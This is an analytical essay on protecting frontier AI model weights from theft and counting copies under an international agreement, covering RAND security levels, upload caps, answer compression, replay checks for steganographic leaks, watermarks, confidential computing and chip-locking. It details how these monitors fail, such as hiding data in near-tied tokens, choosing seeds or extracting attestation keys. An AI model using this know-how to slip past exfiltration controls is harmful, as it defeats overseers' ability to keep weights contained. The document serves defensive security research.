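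Above SL3, the promises are weaker than they used to be. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, but it has since dropped that promise. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, summarises the reasoning that some safeguards make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise the careful company falls behind.

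The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and SL4 appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic thinks security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" would probably be necessary for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could fully automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. For the second kind, the company itself plans to keep comprehensive logs of AI development, have AI search them for threats, and fund "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers.

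Two of those research projects were under way by April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The published roadmap is redacted, partly to avoid telling attackers how the current defences work. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't judge how close the company is to SL4, and a foreign inspector would be asking for details that Anthropic has good reason to hide.

Under the policy, Anthropic would design its defences against attackers outside any credible safety regime, and it thinks that members of such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. This is reasonable if the worry is misuse, because a thief inside the regime would be under the same rules. But it would not work in an agreement about counting copies, because a copy stolen by a treaty partner would make the count wrong just as any other stolen copy would.

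Anthropic has recently shown that it will accept some delay for security. On 30 November 2026 it postponed its newest frontier model by six weeks, and Amodei said the company might wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The stated purpose was stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking, so the delay is only weak evidence about how well the company guards its weights.

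Staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also contributed to the SL5 work. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Google DeepMind's former one and several people at Anthropic, but note that the people listed don't necessarily endorse the whole document. People who have run security at all three companies have helped work out what SL5 would take, though this doesn't commit the companies to meeting it.

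Outsiders may also learn little when something goes wrong. After a significant breach in 2023, OpenAI didn't notify the authorities, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. IAPS cites the case in arguing for better reporting, and points out that most AI companies have no general duty to report such incidents.

### What the law requires

Existing laws require some protection for weights, but none of the main ones requires a particular RAND security level or limits the number of sites. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. New York law also requires such frameworks, according to Anthropic's *Policy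 on the AI Exponential*.

SB 53's reporting rules, as enacted in 2025, count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. They would not cover a spy who copies the weights and uses them quietly. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal legislation would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights (Anthropic, 2026). Congress has not passed such a law.

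A broader reporting duty would cost little compared with a shielded building. Everyone who relied on the list of declared sites would learn from a theft report that the list was incomplete, though the report wouldn't recover the stolen copy. The duty would work only for thefts that the company notices, and RAND points out that advanced intruders usually go undetected for years.

### Could a company serve customers from such sites?

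RAND's SL5 benchmark isolates the weights completely "except for production use", a large exception that covers serving customers. RAND called for research into sealed devices for running models, similar to those that banks and others use to hold cryptographic keys. In 2025, Thiergart was still asking whether inference could continue at all under SL5.

The 2026 draft avoids the problem by leaving customers out, with no publicly accessible systems on its network. It is meant mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect the best models to produce more of their value through such research than through sales. This is a forecast by people who want companies to adopt SL5. Developers also need paying customers to cover their computing bills.

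A design that serves no customers is enough for rules that apply before release, such as a waiting period. But to sell the model, the company has to take a copy out of SL5, and the weights are then confined only as well as the sites serving the public protect them.

SL4 looks more realistic for a released model. It allows outside connections through specialised hardware, and RAND included public access among the five settings in which companies need to protect weights. A developer could serve its customers from a few SL4 sites if it accepted longer delays for distant customers and gave up some rented capacity. The weights would have less protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states, which are also the most likely parties to an agreement on frontier AI.

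### Would it slow research too much?

Some of the strongest warnings about lost productivity come from people who want better security. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, that American security clearances take too long, and that frontier engineers don't want to move to the desert to be near a data centre. RAND's experts disagreed most about such measures. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company cuts the number of people with access to roughly the low tens. Others considered that unnecessary, unjustified or impossible.

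The 2026 draft partly answers the objection. Researchers can work in protected offices in cities such as San Francisco, with encrypted links to distant data centres, and most experimental code runs outside the enclaves. People outside the enclaves can query the model without being able to read its weights. RAND also expected well-designed access software to reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

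Confinement also means that engineers can't debug a program interactively next to the weights, and that every change to the enclave's software has to be tested and signed. Training one model across several sites may become infeasible. That would hurt most when a company can't get enough power or chips in one place, which is a common reason for spreading out a training run. At SL5, RAND also wants security to take priority over keeping the service running, so an engineer might not be allowed to plug in a diagnostic device during an outage.

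A company that confines its weights alone gives its competitors an advantage, which is essentially why Anthropic won't promise SL4 unilaterally. An international agreement would reduce that advantage because every frontier developer would lose some speed. Supporters may not mind the delay if the agreement is meant to slow AI down. Lost productivity is a good reason to doubt that companies will confine their weights voluntarily, but a much weaker argument against requiring all of them to do it.

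### Do fewer sites make easier targets?

Keeping weights at fewer sites makes theft harder but sabotage easier. A thief needs only one copy, so every extra site is another chance to steal it. Stopping a rival's work means hitting every site that matters, which is easier when there are fewer of them. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply once AI does much of the work of AI research, because a developer that loses even a few weeks then might never catch up. RAND's catalogue includes armed break-ins, and the Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 showed that data centres can become military targets.

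A company can protect itself against losing the weights by keeping an encrypted stored copy in a second enclave, which the inspector would add to the list of sites. Losing the chips would be worse, since no company has a hundred thousand spares. But a company could spread its chips across five or ten sites. That list would still be short enough to inspect, and no single strike would end the work.

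Declaring the sites would also help a rival target them, though it might reveal little that the rival didn't already know. A site with 100,000 chips draws about 120 megawatts, based on the 1.2 kilowatts per chip implied by Scher and Thiergart's figures for a hidden cluster. Foreign intelligence agencies have probably found most buildings of that size, but the declaration would show them which ones hold the restricted model.

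An attacker could also sabotage a model covertly, by tampering with training data or equipment so that the model slowly gets worse without anyone knowing why. A handful of sites with screened suppliers and signed code should resist this better than dozens of rented ones. Their security would still depend on the components inside them, and IAPS reports that AI data centres currently use some components made in China.

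## Can a limit on outgoing data keep the weights in?

The SL5 draft's limit on how much data may leave a site relies on the weights being far larger than the model's answers. A page of English takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the 1-terabyte model in the earlier examples is as big as about 330 million pages.

Ryan Greenblatt worked out how such a limit could protect a model in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which first appeared on the Alignment Forum on 6 February 2024. Greenblatt assumed the general idea was already well known, but later papers credit this post. A cap is attractive because a company can simply count the bits that pass through a cable, whereas it can't be sure that its servers have no flaws. Greenblatt suggests a data centre with a single entrance for people, power and cables, several independent devices that each count the outgoing traffic,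 and a cable that physically can't carry more than a set rate.

### How long a leak takes

The basic relation is a division:

days to leak = size of the weights ÷ data per day that could carry them unnoticed

A thief who can send out 1 gigabyte of data a day needs 1,000 days to steal a 1-terabyte model. At 100 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 10 days, and at 1 terabyte a day, it takes one day.

The company can't set the cap below what its customers need. In the post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Roy Rinberg of Harvard estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day, so a cap alone would delay the theft of a model's weights by about one day. The estimate is rough and probably too low. It starts from a trillion tokens a day at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. It counts 2 bytes per token, because a token stored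 as its number in the model's vocabulary takes up about half the space it does as written text. That makes 2 terabytes a day, but the post mistakenly gives half a terabyte. Correcting the error raises the estimate for OpenAI to 4 terabytes a day. A reader of the post, starting from other token counts, estimated that each data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes a day and that a frontier model's weights fall in the same size range. One day is therefore a fair round figure for how long a cap alone would delay the theft of a popular model's weights.

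Much depends on whether the theft would go unnoticed. A thief who filled the whole terabyte with weights would have to replace every customer's answer, and customers would complain within minutes. Rinberg accepts this objection and suggests scaling the figure by the share of traffic a thief can corrupt, so a thief limited to a tenth of it would need ten days. But the cap has to leave room for busy hours, and in quiet hours a thief could use the spare capacity without changing any customer's answer. Some rate limiters reduce this problem by allowing short bursts while keeping a fixed daily limit.

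Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how much data a thief could get out. They assume that the thief controls at most 200,000 accounts, which receive ordinary-looking answers, and that a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data. If each account gets ten pages of text a day, the thief collects 0.6 gigabytes a day, and a terabyte takes about four and a half years. If each account also gets a picture and half an hour of speech a day, the terabyte takes less than two days, and adding half an hour of video cuts that to about an hour. The defender's advantage therefore depends on sending out only text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the systems that produce sound and pictures physically apart from the language model, so that only text has to leave the building where the weights are kept. This won't work for a model that produces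 the pictures itself.

Slowing a leak helps only if somebody is likely to find it. If the company has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the leak on any given day, the thief has a 13 per cent chance (0.99^200) of finishing a 200-day leak. If the daily chance of noticing is 0.1 per cent, the value Brown and colleagues use, the thief's chance is 82 per cent.

Greenblatt originally hoped that a limit on outgoing data could prevent the full weights from ever leaving, not just delay it. This would work if a model's answers over its whole life added up to less data than its weights, because a company could then set a lifetime cap smaller than the weights. Greenblatt's example was a future model of 100 terabytes that writes a short book for each of 8 billion people. With very good compression, all those books would come to 10 terabytes. Popular models have turned out to be smaller than the one in this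 example and to produce more output. A 1-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte a day would reach such a cap within a day.

Limiting outgoing data is a more realistic way to protect a model that a company hasn't released. Greenblatt proposes putting researchers who use the model heavily in a neighbouring building with its own cap, so that most of what the model writes never reaches the outside world. Even without the separate building, the volume of output would be modest. Rinberg asked about 20 AI safety researchers, who together drew roughly 0.7 gigabytes a day from models. At that rate, a thousand employees would draw 35 gigabytes a day, and a thief who could use all of it to smuggle out the weights would need 29 days.

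Greenblatt, who disclaims expertise in security, guessed that the proposal had about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break the building's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance of being useful even without such a guarantee. At least one developer, Anthropic, has adopted the idea. In May 2025 it listed caps on outgoing data among its protections against non-state attackers. *Activating ASL3 protections* said the company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet that low. The company also said that setting up the caps had forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems.

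### Making the answers smaller

A company can lower the cap without cutting off its customers if it compresses the text first. Greenblatt's scheme uses a second, weaker model whose theft would matter little. One copy runs beside the strong model, and another runs on the other side of the capped connection. The strong model writes an answer, and the weak model inside predicts each token from the ones before it. A token that the weak model gave a probability of one half takes 1 bit to send, and one that it gave 99 per cent takes about a seventieth of a bit. The weak model outside makes the same predictions and uses the bits to rebuild the exact text.

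Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how well this works on real chatbot conversations. A general-purpose small model reduced the text to 18 per cent of its size. Add-ons trained on particular topics, such as programming or fiction, reduced it to 9 per cent, or 10 per cent when the software had to choose the add-on from the customer's prompt alone. At 10 per cent, a terabyte of daily text fits into 100 gigabytes, and the leak takes ten days instead of one. This is a useful gain, but the compressed text still takes about one and a half bits per token, far more than the tenth of a bit assumed in Greenblatt's optimistic case.

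Other methods change the text. When the researchers told the model to rewrite its solutions to competition maths problems as briefly as possible, the result compressed to between 3 and 4 per cent. Their most extreme method sends 10 bits. The weak model outside drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. The strong model can reproduce the questions by running the same weak model, so only its ten replies have to leave.

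This repaired between 7 and 72 per cent of the weak model's mistakes on problems the strong model could solve, depending on the test. Most of the improvement came from the questions, though. On a set of school maths problems, the weak model repaired 23 per cent of its mistakes with the strong model's replies and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions. The strong model could also see the correct solutions when it replied, which it couldn't do in ordinary use. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production.

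Even the exact method is fragile because both copies of the weak model have to compute identical probabilities. A tiny rounding difference between two machines can garble the rest of the message.

### Replaying a sample of the answers

A competent thief will disguise the weights rather than send them out as rows of digits. With steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking one, the thief can encode them in the choice of words. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes flagging outgoing text to which a language model assigns low probability. This catches crude attempts, but a careful thief can evade it by choosing words that sound natural.

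*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test, a replay that checks whether the model would have produced the exact words in the answer. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random. The draw depends on a seed, a starting number from which a computer generates a fixed series of random-looking numbers. The same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore produce the same answer every time, so a word that somebody swapped in to carry hidden data will stand out.

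1. A gateway between the inference servers and the customers logs every prompt and answer, with the seed and the exact versions of the model and its code.
2. An isolated server with a trusted copy of the model takes a random sample from the log.
3. This server reads each prompt and answer in a single pass and calculates, for every position, which token the model should have drawn given the words before it. If it wrote a fresh answer instead, one different word would send everything after it in another direction.
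4. The server scores each token by how likely an honest run with that seed was to produce it.
5. A token with a very low score counts as suspicious if it was at least among the model's likeliest choices (the top eight, in the main results) and as dangerous if it wasn't. The security team investigates unusual numbers of either.

A server can process tokens three to five times as fast when reading existing text as when writing new text, so rechecking every answer would add between a fifth and a third to the computing bill. Checking only a sample would cost far less. The sample size needed depends on the share of answers that carry hidden data, and hardly at all on the total number of answers. If one answer in a hundred carries hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least a hundred.

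### Why honest runs differ, and how much can hide there

In practice, the same model with the same seed doesn't always produce the same text. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. An inference server batches many customers' requests together, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token is sampled when two are nearly tied.

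The researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. About 95 per cent of the distinct openings that the answers shared were always followed by the same token, and nearly all the rest were followed by one of two. When the researchers ran a small Llama model on their own machine, the share with only one next token rose to 99.8 per cent. Most of the variation seems to come from busy shared servers.

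A thief can hide data only in this leftover variation, by choosing among the tokens the check would accept. If only one is acceptable, the thief can convey nothing, while a choice between two carries 1 bit and a choice among eight carries 3 bits. Without any check, a free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries about 17 bits. In the researchers' simplified example, the check would accept two tokens at 2 per cent of positions and one token at the rest. The thief then gets an average of 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.1 per cent of the 17. The calculation doesn't depend on the thief's method, because it measures the total room available for hidden data.

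Real positions are messier, so the measured limit is looser. The researchers tested two Llama models and two Qwen models with between 3 and 30 billion weights, on 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left a thief less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the outgoing text, which slows a leak at least 200 times. With a terabyte of daily text, that is at most 5 gigabytes a day, and a 1-terabyte model takes more than 200 days to leave instead of about one. (The paper's introduction gives the traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but a later graph uses 1 terabyte a day, and only that fits the one-day starting point.)

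The check wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of honest tokens, or one in 10,000. The abstract omits the per cent sign, which would make the rate one in a hundred, but the graphs are in per cent. At one in 10,000, about one honest 500-token answer in twenty would contain a flagged token. Checking a terabyte of text a day, which is some 500 billion tokens, would raise 50 million false alarms daily.

No security team can investigate each alarm individually, so it has to look for clusters, for example around one customer or one machine. The researchers recommend no particular way of grouping the alarms because a defender can't know how a thief will spread the leak. The company could instead hold back each answer until it passes the check and have the model rewrite the ones that fail. The check would then block leaks instead of just detecting them, but it would cause some delay and have to be run on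 every answer.

### What the replay check takes on trust

The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. The log must be complete and impossible to alter afterwards, because an answer that leaves without a record escapes the check. The thief must not be able to predict or influence the sample, or they will hide the data in answers that nobody rechecks. The gateway must match every outgoing message to an incoming request. There must also be no side channel, which is a way to send data other than through the words themselves, such as by varying the delays between messages.

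The seeds need protection too. A thief who can choose them can try one after another until an honest run produces words that encode the right data, and that answer will pass a replay. The paper is inconsistent about who can set the seed, because its main threat model lets outside users do so, while an appendix assumes that no attacker can influence it and recommends against letting users set it. A company that wants the full benefit should follow the appendix.

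Finally, the company has to trust the replaying server. It holds another copy of the weights, so it belongs on any list of copies, and a thief who took it over could switch off the alarm. It is easier to defend than the servers it checks, because it doesn't have to be fast and sends out little except verdicts. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest disconnecting it from the network almost entirely, or having separate teams run several replaying servers.

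All this describes a company checking its own machines. A foreign inspector couldn't trust the log or the server. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes a version in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

The evidence also has gaps. The largest model tested was a small fraction of the size of a frontier model, and results were slightly worse on long prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens. The experiments didn't cover a method many companies use to speed up inference, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to approve, though the researchers explain how to extend the check to it. Some versions of this method accept any drafted token that is likely enough, which would give a thief more room to hide data. A thief could also look for prompts that produce unusually many near-ties. Neither confinement nor the check protects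 against distillation.

### What happens when the thief compresses the weights

Thieves can compress the weights, just as defenders can compress text. Brown and colleagues found that compression can cut the amount of data thieves must send out by a factor of 16 or more with little loss of ability. However, they ran the full tests on only two small models, and the larger one lost more ability. Compressing the terabyte in the example by a factor of 16 would leave 62.5 gigabytes to send.

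| Defence | Data a thief could use per day | Time for 1 terabyte | Time after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at the level of ordinary text traffic | 1 terabyte | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Compressed answers and a cap to match | 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 15 hours |
| Replay check that leaves 0.5 per cent | 5 gigabytes | 200 days | 12.5 days |

The last column somewhat understates the time a thief would need if the model's owner already stores each weight in one byte, as in the earlier examples. Brown and colleagues calculate the sixteenfold gain from two bytes per weight. Starting from one byte, the gain is only eightfold, so the 12.5 days become 25.

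The gains in the second and third rows don't multiply, because the replay check limits the thief's choice of words and exact compression of the answers doesn't change the number of words. But each defence still helps if the other fails. For example, if the thief defeats the replay server, the cap still limits the leak to 100 gigabytes a day.

A leak that takes two to four weeks gives a security team enough time if it notices intruders within days, but not if the intruders are advanced ones, who according to RAND usually go undetected for years. To stretch the leak of a compressed model back to 200 days, the company would have to limit the thief to about 0.3 gigabytes a day. A cap that low is not feasible for a popular chatbot, but it may be for an unreleased model whose users mostly work inside the protected buildings. Two hundred days is also a sensible target for a released model, because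 downloadable models have recently lagged behind the frontier by less than that, so the stolen copy might be no better than a free download. A stolen copy of an unreleased model would keep its value for longer.

Brown and colleagues tried two ways of making the weights themselves harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10 per cent. The other method, which Greenblatt had also suggested, rearranges the weights at intervals without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers could easily undo this for a single layer of a small model, but rebuilding a whole model was much harder. The thief also has to compress a large model on the company's own servers, and the company might notice the computing this takes.

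### Marking the weights

A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that identifies a particular copy. Brown and colleagues made very small changes to weights scattered through one layer of a model to encode 128 bits of information about when and where the copy was made. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip. After they trained the model further, as a thief might do to adapt it, fewer than 3 per cent of the mark's bits were wrong, so an error-correcting code could recover the whole message.

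If every site holds a differently marked copy, the company can tell from a leaked file which site it came from and roughly when. It can then look for how the file got out and use the mark as evidence in court. Brown and colleagues consider this the most attractive of the defences they tried because it takes few resources and is reasonably robust. But they didn't test it against anyone deliberately trying to remove the mark. Heavy compression also changes the weights far more than a little extra training does, so the mark might not survive if a thief compresses the weights to get them out.

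A watermark can't stop a leak or reveal that one has happened. The company needs the stolen file to read the mark, and a spy agency that runs its copy in a closed building will never hand it over. Watermarks are therefore most useful against thieves who sell or publish what they take. They help someone counting running copies explain an extra copy that has already turned up.

### The other way out

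Weights can leave a data centre over its internet connection or, as Karvonen puts it, on a hard drive going out of the front door. Every calculation above assumes the first route. Brown and colleagues exclude a thief who can copy the weights to a USB drive, and Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues exclude one who can walk off with the storage device.

Greenblatt considers it a big win to force thieves to use the second route, since they then have to get a person into a guarded building and out again. The proposal includes X-raying everyone who leaves and having maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another, though Greenblatt concedes that a metal scanner could miss a storage device made of something else. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. An employee who got one past the guards would move as much data in a minute as the network could in 200 days, and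 neither the cap nor the replay check would detect it.

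## Could weights be tied to known chips instead of known buildings?

A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can read them. It would then matter much less where the file ended up, because a thief without those chips couldn't decrypt it. Scher and Thiergart compare this idea with confinement. They also consider keeping one necessary piece of the model in a monitored centre, and making nearly all AI chips run only approved models.

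### Encrypting the weights for particular chips

In public-key encryption, anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. If every AI chip has its own private key, a developer can lock the weights so that only chips on a chosen list can run them. In practice, the developer would encrypt the large weight file once with a single model key, then lock that small key separately for each listed chip. An inspector then has to find the listed chips instead of every copy of the file, which Scher and Thiergart consider much easier.

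The chip also has to keep the weights secret after decrypting them, which is the purpose of confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network, but a computer has to decrypt the file to use it, and an administrator can then read it from memory. With confidential computing, the hardware sets aside a protected area whose contents the machine's operator can't read or change through software. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how an encrypted model gets into one:

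1. The server starts the protected area, and the software inside asks for the model key.
2. The main processor and the AI chips produce signed reports that identify the hardware and the software it is running. This is called attestation.
3. A verification service checks the signatures and compares the reports with a list of approved versions.
4. If everything matches, a separate server called a key broker sends the model key into the protected area.
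5. The software decrypts the weights there, out of the operator's sight.

Attestation depends on a secret key inside the chip. According to an older white paper from NVIDIA, the company burns a private key into fuses on each H100, keeps the matching public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture. A foreign government would have to trust that NVIDIA had destroyed them. Each attestation report carries a signature that traces back to this key. It also includes a random number from whoever requested the report, so nobody can reuse an old one.

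The protected area used to be too small for a frontier model. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) puts the limit at eight chips. Eight H100s are too few for the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples, and the links between them carry unencrypted data. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt those links. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the protection extends to a whole rack of Vera Rubin chips, so size is no longer much of an obstacle.

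A harder problem is that NVIDIA designed this scheme to protect a model's owner from whoever runs the servers, whereas in an agreement between states the owner is also a suspect. The owner had the unencrypted weights when it trained the model, and if it controls the key broker, it can add any chip to the list. An inspector would want joint control of the broker, and would want the weights encrypted from the first checkpoint.

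### When someone can touch the machine

In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys despite the confidential-computing features of Intel and AMD processors. SC Media reported that they could also extract attestation keys, which undermines the protection on NVIDIA's AI chips as well, because those chips rely on an Intel or AMD processor beside them. If attestation keys leak, a key broker can no longer distinguish a protected machine from an unprotected one. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used the method outside the laboratory.

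The chip makers replied that they don't promise to stop these physical attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view and planned no fix. NVIDIA promises a little more. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" among the threats its design should withstand, but exclude "sophisticated" ones.

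These limits make sense for the customers who buy the chips. A bank that rents a cloud server worries mainly about hackers and curious administrators, and the cloud company would lose its business if it were caught taking machines apart. An inspector has to worry about a host that owns the machines, can spend months alone with them and may have help from an intelligence agency.

The system is also hard for outsiders to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* had to reconstruct how NVIDIA's version works because it is proprietary and highly complex. The paper then tested whether data stays protected as it moves between the main processor and the AI chip, and its security findings were reported to NVIDIA. Harack and colleagues leave open whether the built-in keys of existing chips are robust enough for international agreements, and Baker and colleagues warn that states may need to replace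 insecure chips.

Harack and colleagues also sketch a check that would rely less on the chip's key. The inspector sends a random problem that a chip can solve in about 50 milliseconds, but only if the declared model is already in its memory. Loading a model takes at least seconds, so a chip that was running something else would answer late. If the inspector challenges all the declared chips at once, the host can't use one to answer for another. Nobody has designed a suitable problem yet, and the test would reveal nothing about undeclared chips.

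### Checking where the chips are

Locking weights to a list of chips helps an inspector only if the chips stay where the host says they are. Because no signal travels faster than light, a server at a known place can limit how far away a chip could be by timing its reply. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. Through optical fibre, a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres. Real networks take detours, which make a chip look further away than it is. This method can distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not one building in northern Virginia from the next. Scher and Thiergart also point out that anyone who extracts the private key can fake the chip's location.

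Location checks are already coming into use, because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA began to require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where their chips are (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one very large data centre holds, and estimates their location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

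A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require chip tracking through inspections, company declarations or timed signals. In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed the account. In mid-November the bill could still have been included in the Senate's annual defence bill.

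*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the most careful assessment so far. It concludes that the best method would be to combine timed signals with physical inspections, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. It expects them to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but considers their shortcomings significant and underrated. Producing leads is a reasonable goal for customs enforcement, but an inspector who has to account for every running copy needs much more, since a dozen or so missing chips could run one. Even a perfect location check doesn't show which model a chip is running.

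### Keeping one piece of the model in a monitored centre

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers for every token and passes the result to the next layer. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a host could run most of the layers anywhere, even on chips in secret locations, and keep one layer in a centre that inspectors monitor. Every token would have to pass through the centre, so nobody could run the model without the inspectors knowing. Scher and Thiergart call the idea speculative, but give it the same rating as confinement, "Medium", with one to five years of work.

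The centre would have to be secure against its own host, and the missing layer would have to be impossible for anyone outside the centre to copy or replace. Replacing it looks feasible, though. The 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers, so one layer holds about 3.2 billion weights, less than 1 per cent of the total. Whoever runs the other layers sees the missing layer's inputs and outputs for every token, which is the data needed to train a substitute. A developer that trained the whole model would not need a substitute, because it once had the original layer.

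An outgoing data limit would hardly protect the layer either. Between layers, Llama represents each token as 16,384 numbers, which take up about 33 kilobytes at two bytes each. The same token takes about 4 bytes as text, so the centre would have to send out roughly 8,000 times as much data as it would for text alone. The layer is 6.4 gigabytes, as much as the ordinary traffic for 200,000 tokens. A popular model produces that many tokens in moments, so a cap high enough for normal use could not keep the layer in the centre for long.

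The centre could hold half the layers instead of one. A substitute would then be much harder to train, but inspectors would have to guard half the chips, which removes most of the reason for splitting the model. Distance also slows the model, because it writes one token at a time and data must travel to the centre and back for each one. A centre 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds per token, which would cut a model's speed from 50 tokens a second to about 33.

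Monitoring would also be awkward, because the centre mostly receives lists of numbers instead of readable requests. Scher and Thiergart propose that the outside chips also send all the text to the centre, which would re-run a small share of requests on the full model to check that the text and the numbers match. The centre would then need a complete copy of the weights and the security that confinement requires.

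### Making chips refuse unapproved models

Restrictions on chips could work even after the weights have leaked. If an international authority controlled what nearly all AI chips may run, a thief with a copy of the weights would have almost nothing to run them on. Scher and Thiergart also rate this "Medium" and estimate that it would take two to six years of work.

The chips would need a list of permitted models, because a list of forbidden ones would be too easy to evade. A chip can recognise a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash and leaves the model just as capable. Everyone who fine-tunes a model would therefore need approval for the new version. Harack and colleagues describe a licensing scheme in which hardware runs at full performance only with an exact combination of model, code and settings that an authority has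 signed. They aren't sure hardware could enforce it.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is one proposed way to enforce such rules. It puts a secure processor beside the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The secure processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, or block any computation that lacks a valid signature. For example, it could let the AI chip answer a request only after an approved classifier has checked the request.

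According to IFP, an American think tank, supporters of tying weights to known chips want new hardware for two reasons. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing its data, remain "egregiously expensive" for AI, and software checks are easy to defeat without secure hardware underneath.

FlexHEGs are still mostly a design. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* still listed tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among proposed solutions. Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

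The enclosure may be the hardest part, since the chip's owner could spend years trying to defeat it. A speaker at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, noted that tamper-evident enclosures have limits when an adversary has unlimited time with the hardware. Harack and colleagues describe an enclosure whose physical structure serves as the chip's private key, so that even a slight change destroys the key. They proposed it for mobile devices such as weapons, and don't know whether it would survive normal use. It would suffer less wear in a data centre, and inspectors could visit it there, but a false alarm would still ruin an expensive chip.

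Even a perfect enclosure would not restrict chips that lack one. Scher and Thiergart consider universal restrictions possible but very difficult if a model needs more than about 64 of the most advanced chips. The trillion-weight model in the earlier examples needs only 13 H100s, or four of the newest chips. Companies have already sold huge numbers of H100s without such restrictions, and CSET calls it "indisputable" that smugglers divert AI chips to countries barred from buying them.

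Scher and Thiergart think universal restrictions are probably infeasible if the model runs on consumer hardware. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of 16 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. A single home computer could also read the weights from its disk as it needed them. At 5 gigabytes a second, it would take 100 seconds per token and 14 hours for a 500-token answer. But many models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If that fraction were a twentieth, the same answer would take about 42 minutes. Restricting only data-centre chips could therefore stop a state from secretly running thousands of copies at a useful speed, but it could not stop somebody who needs a few dozen answers.

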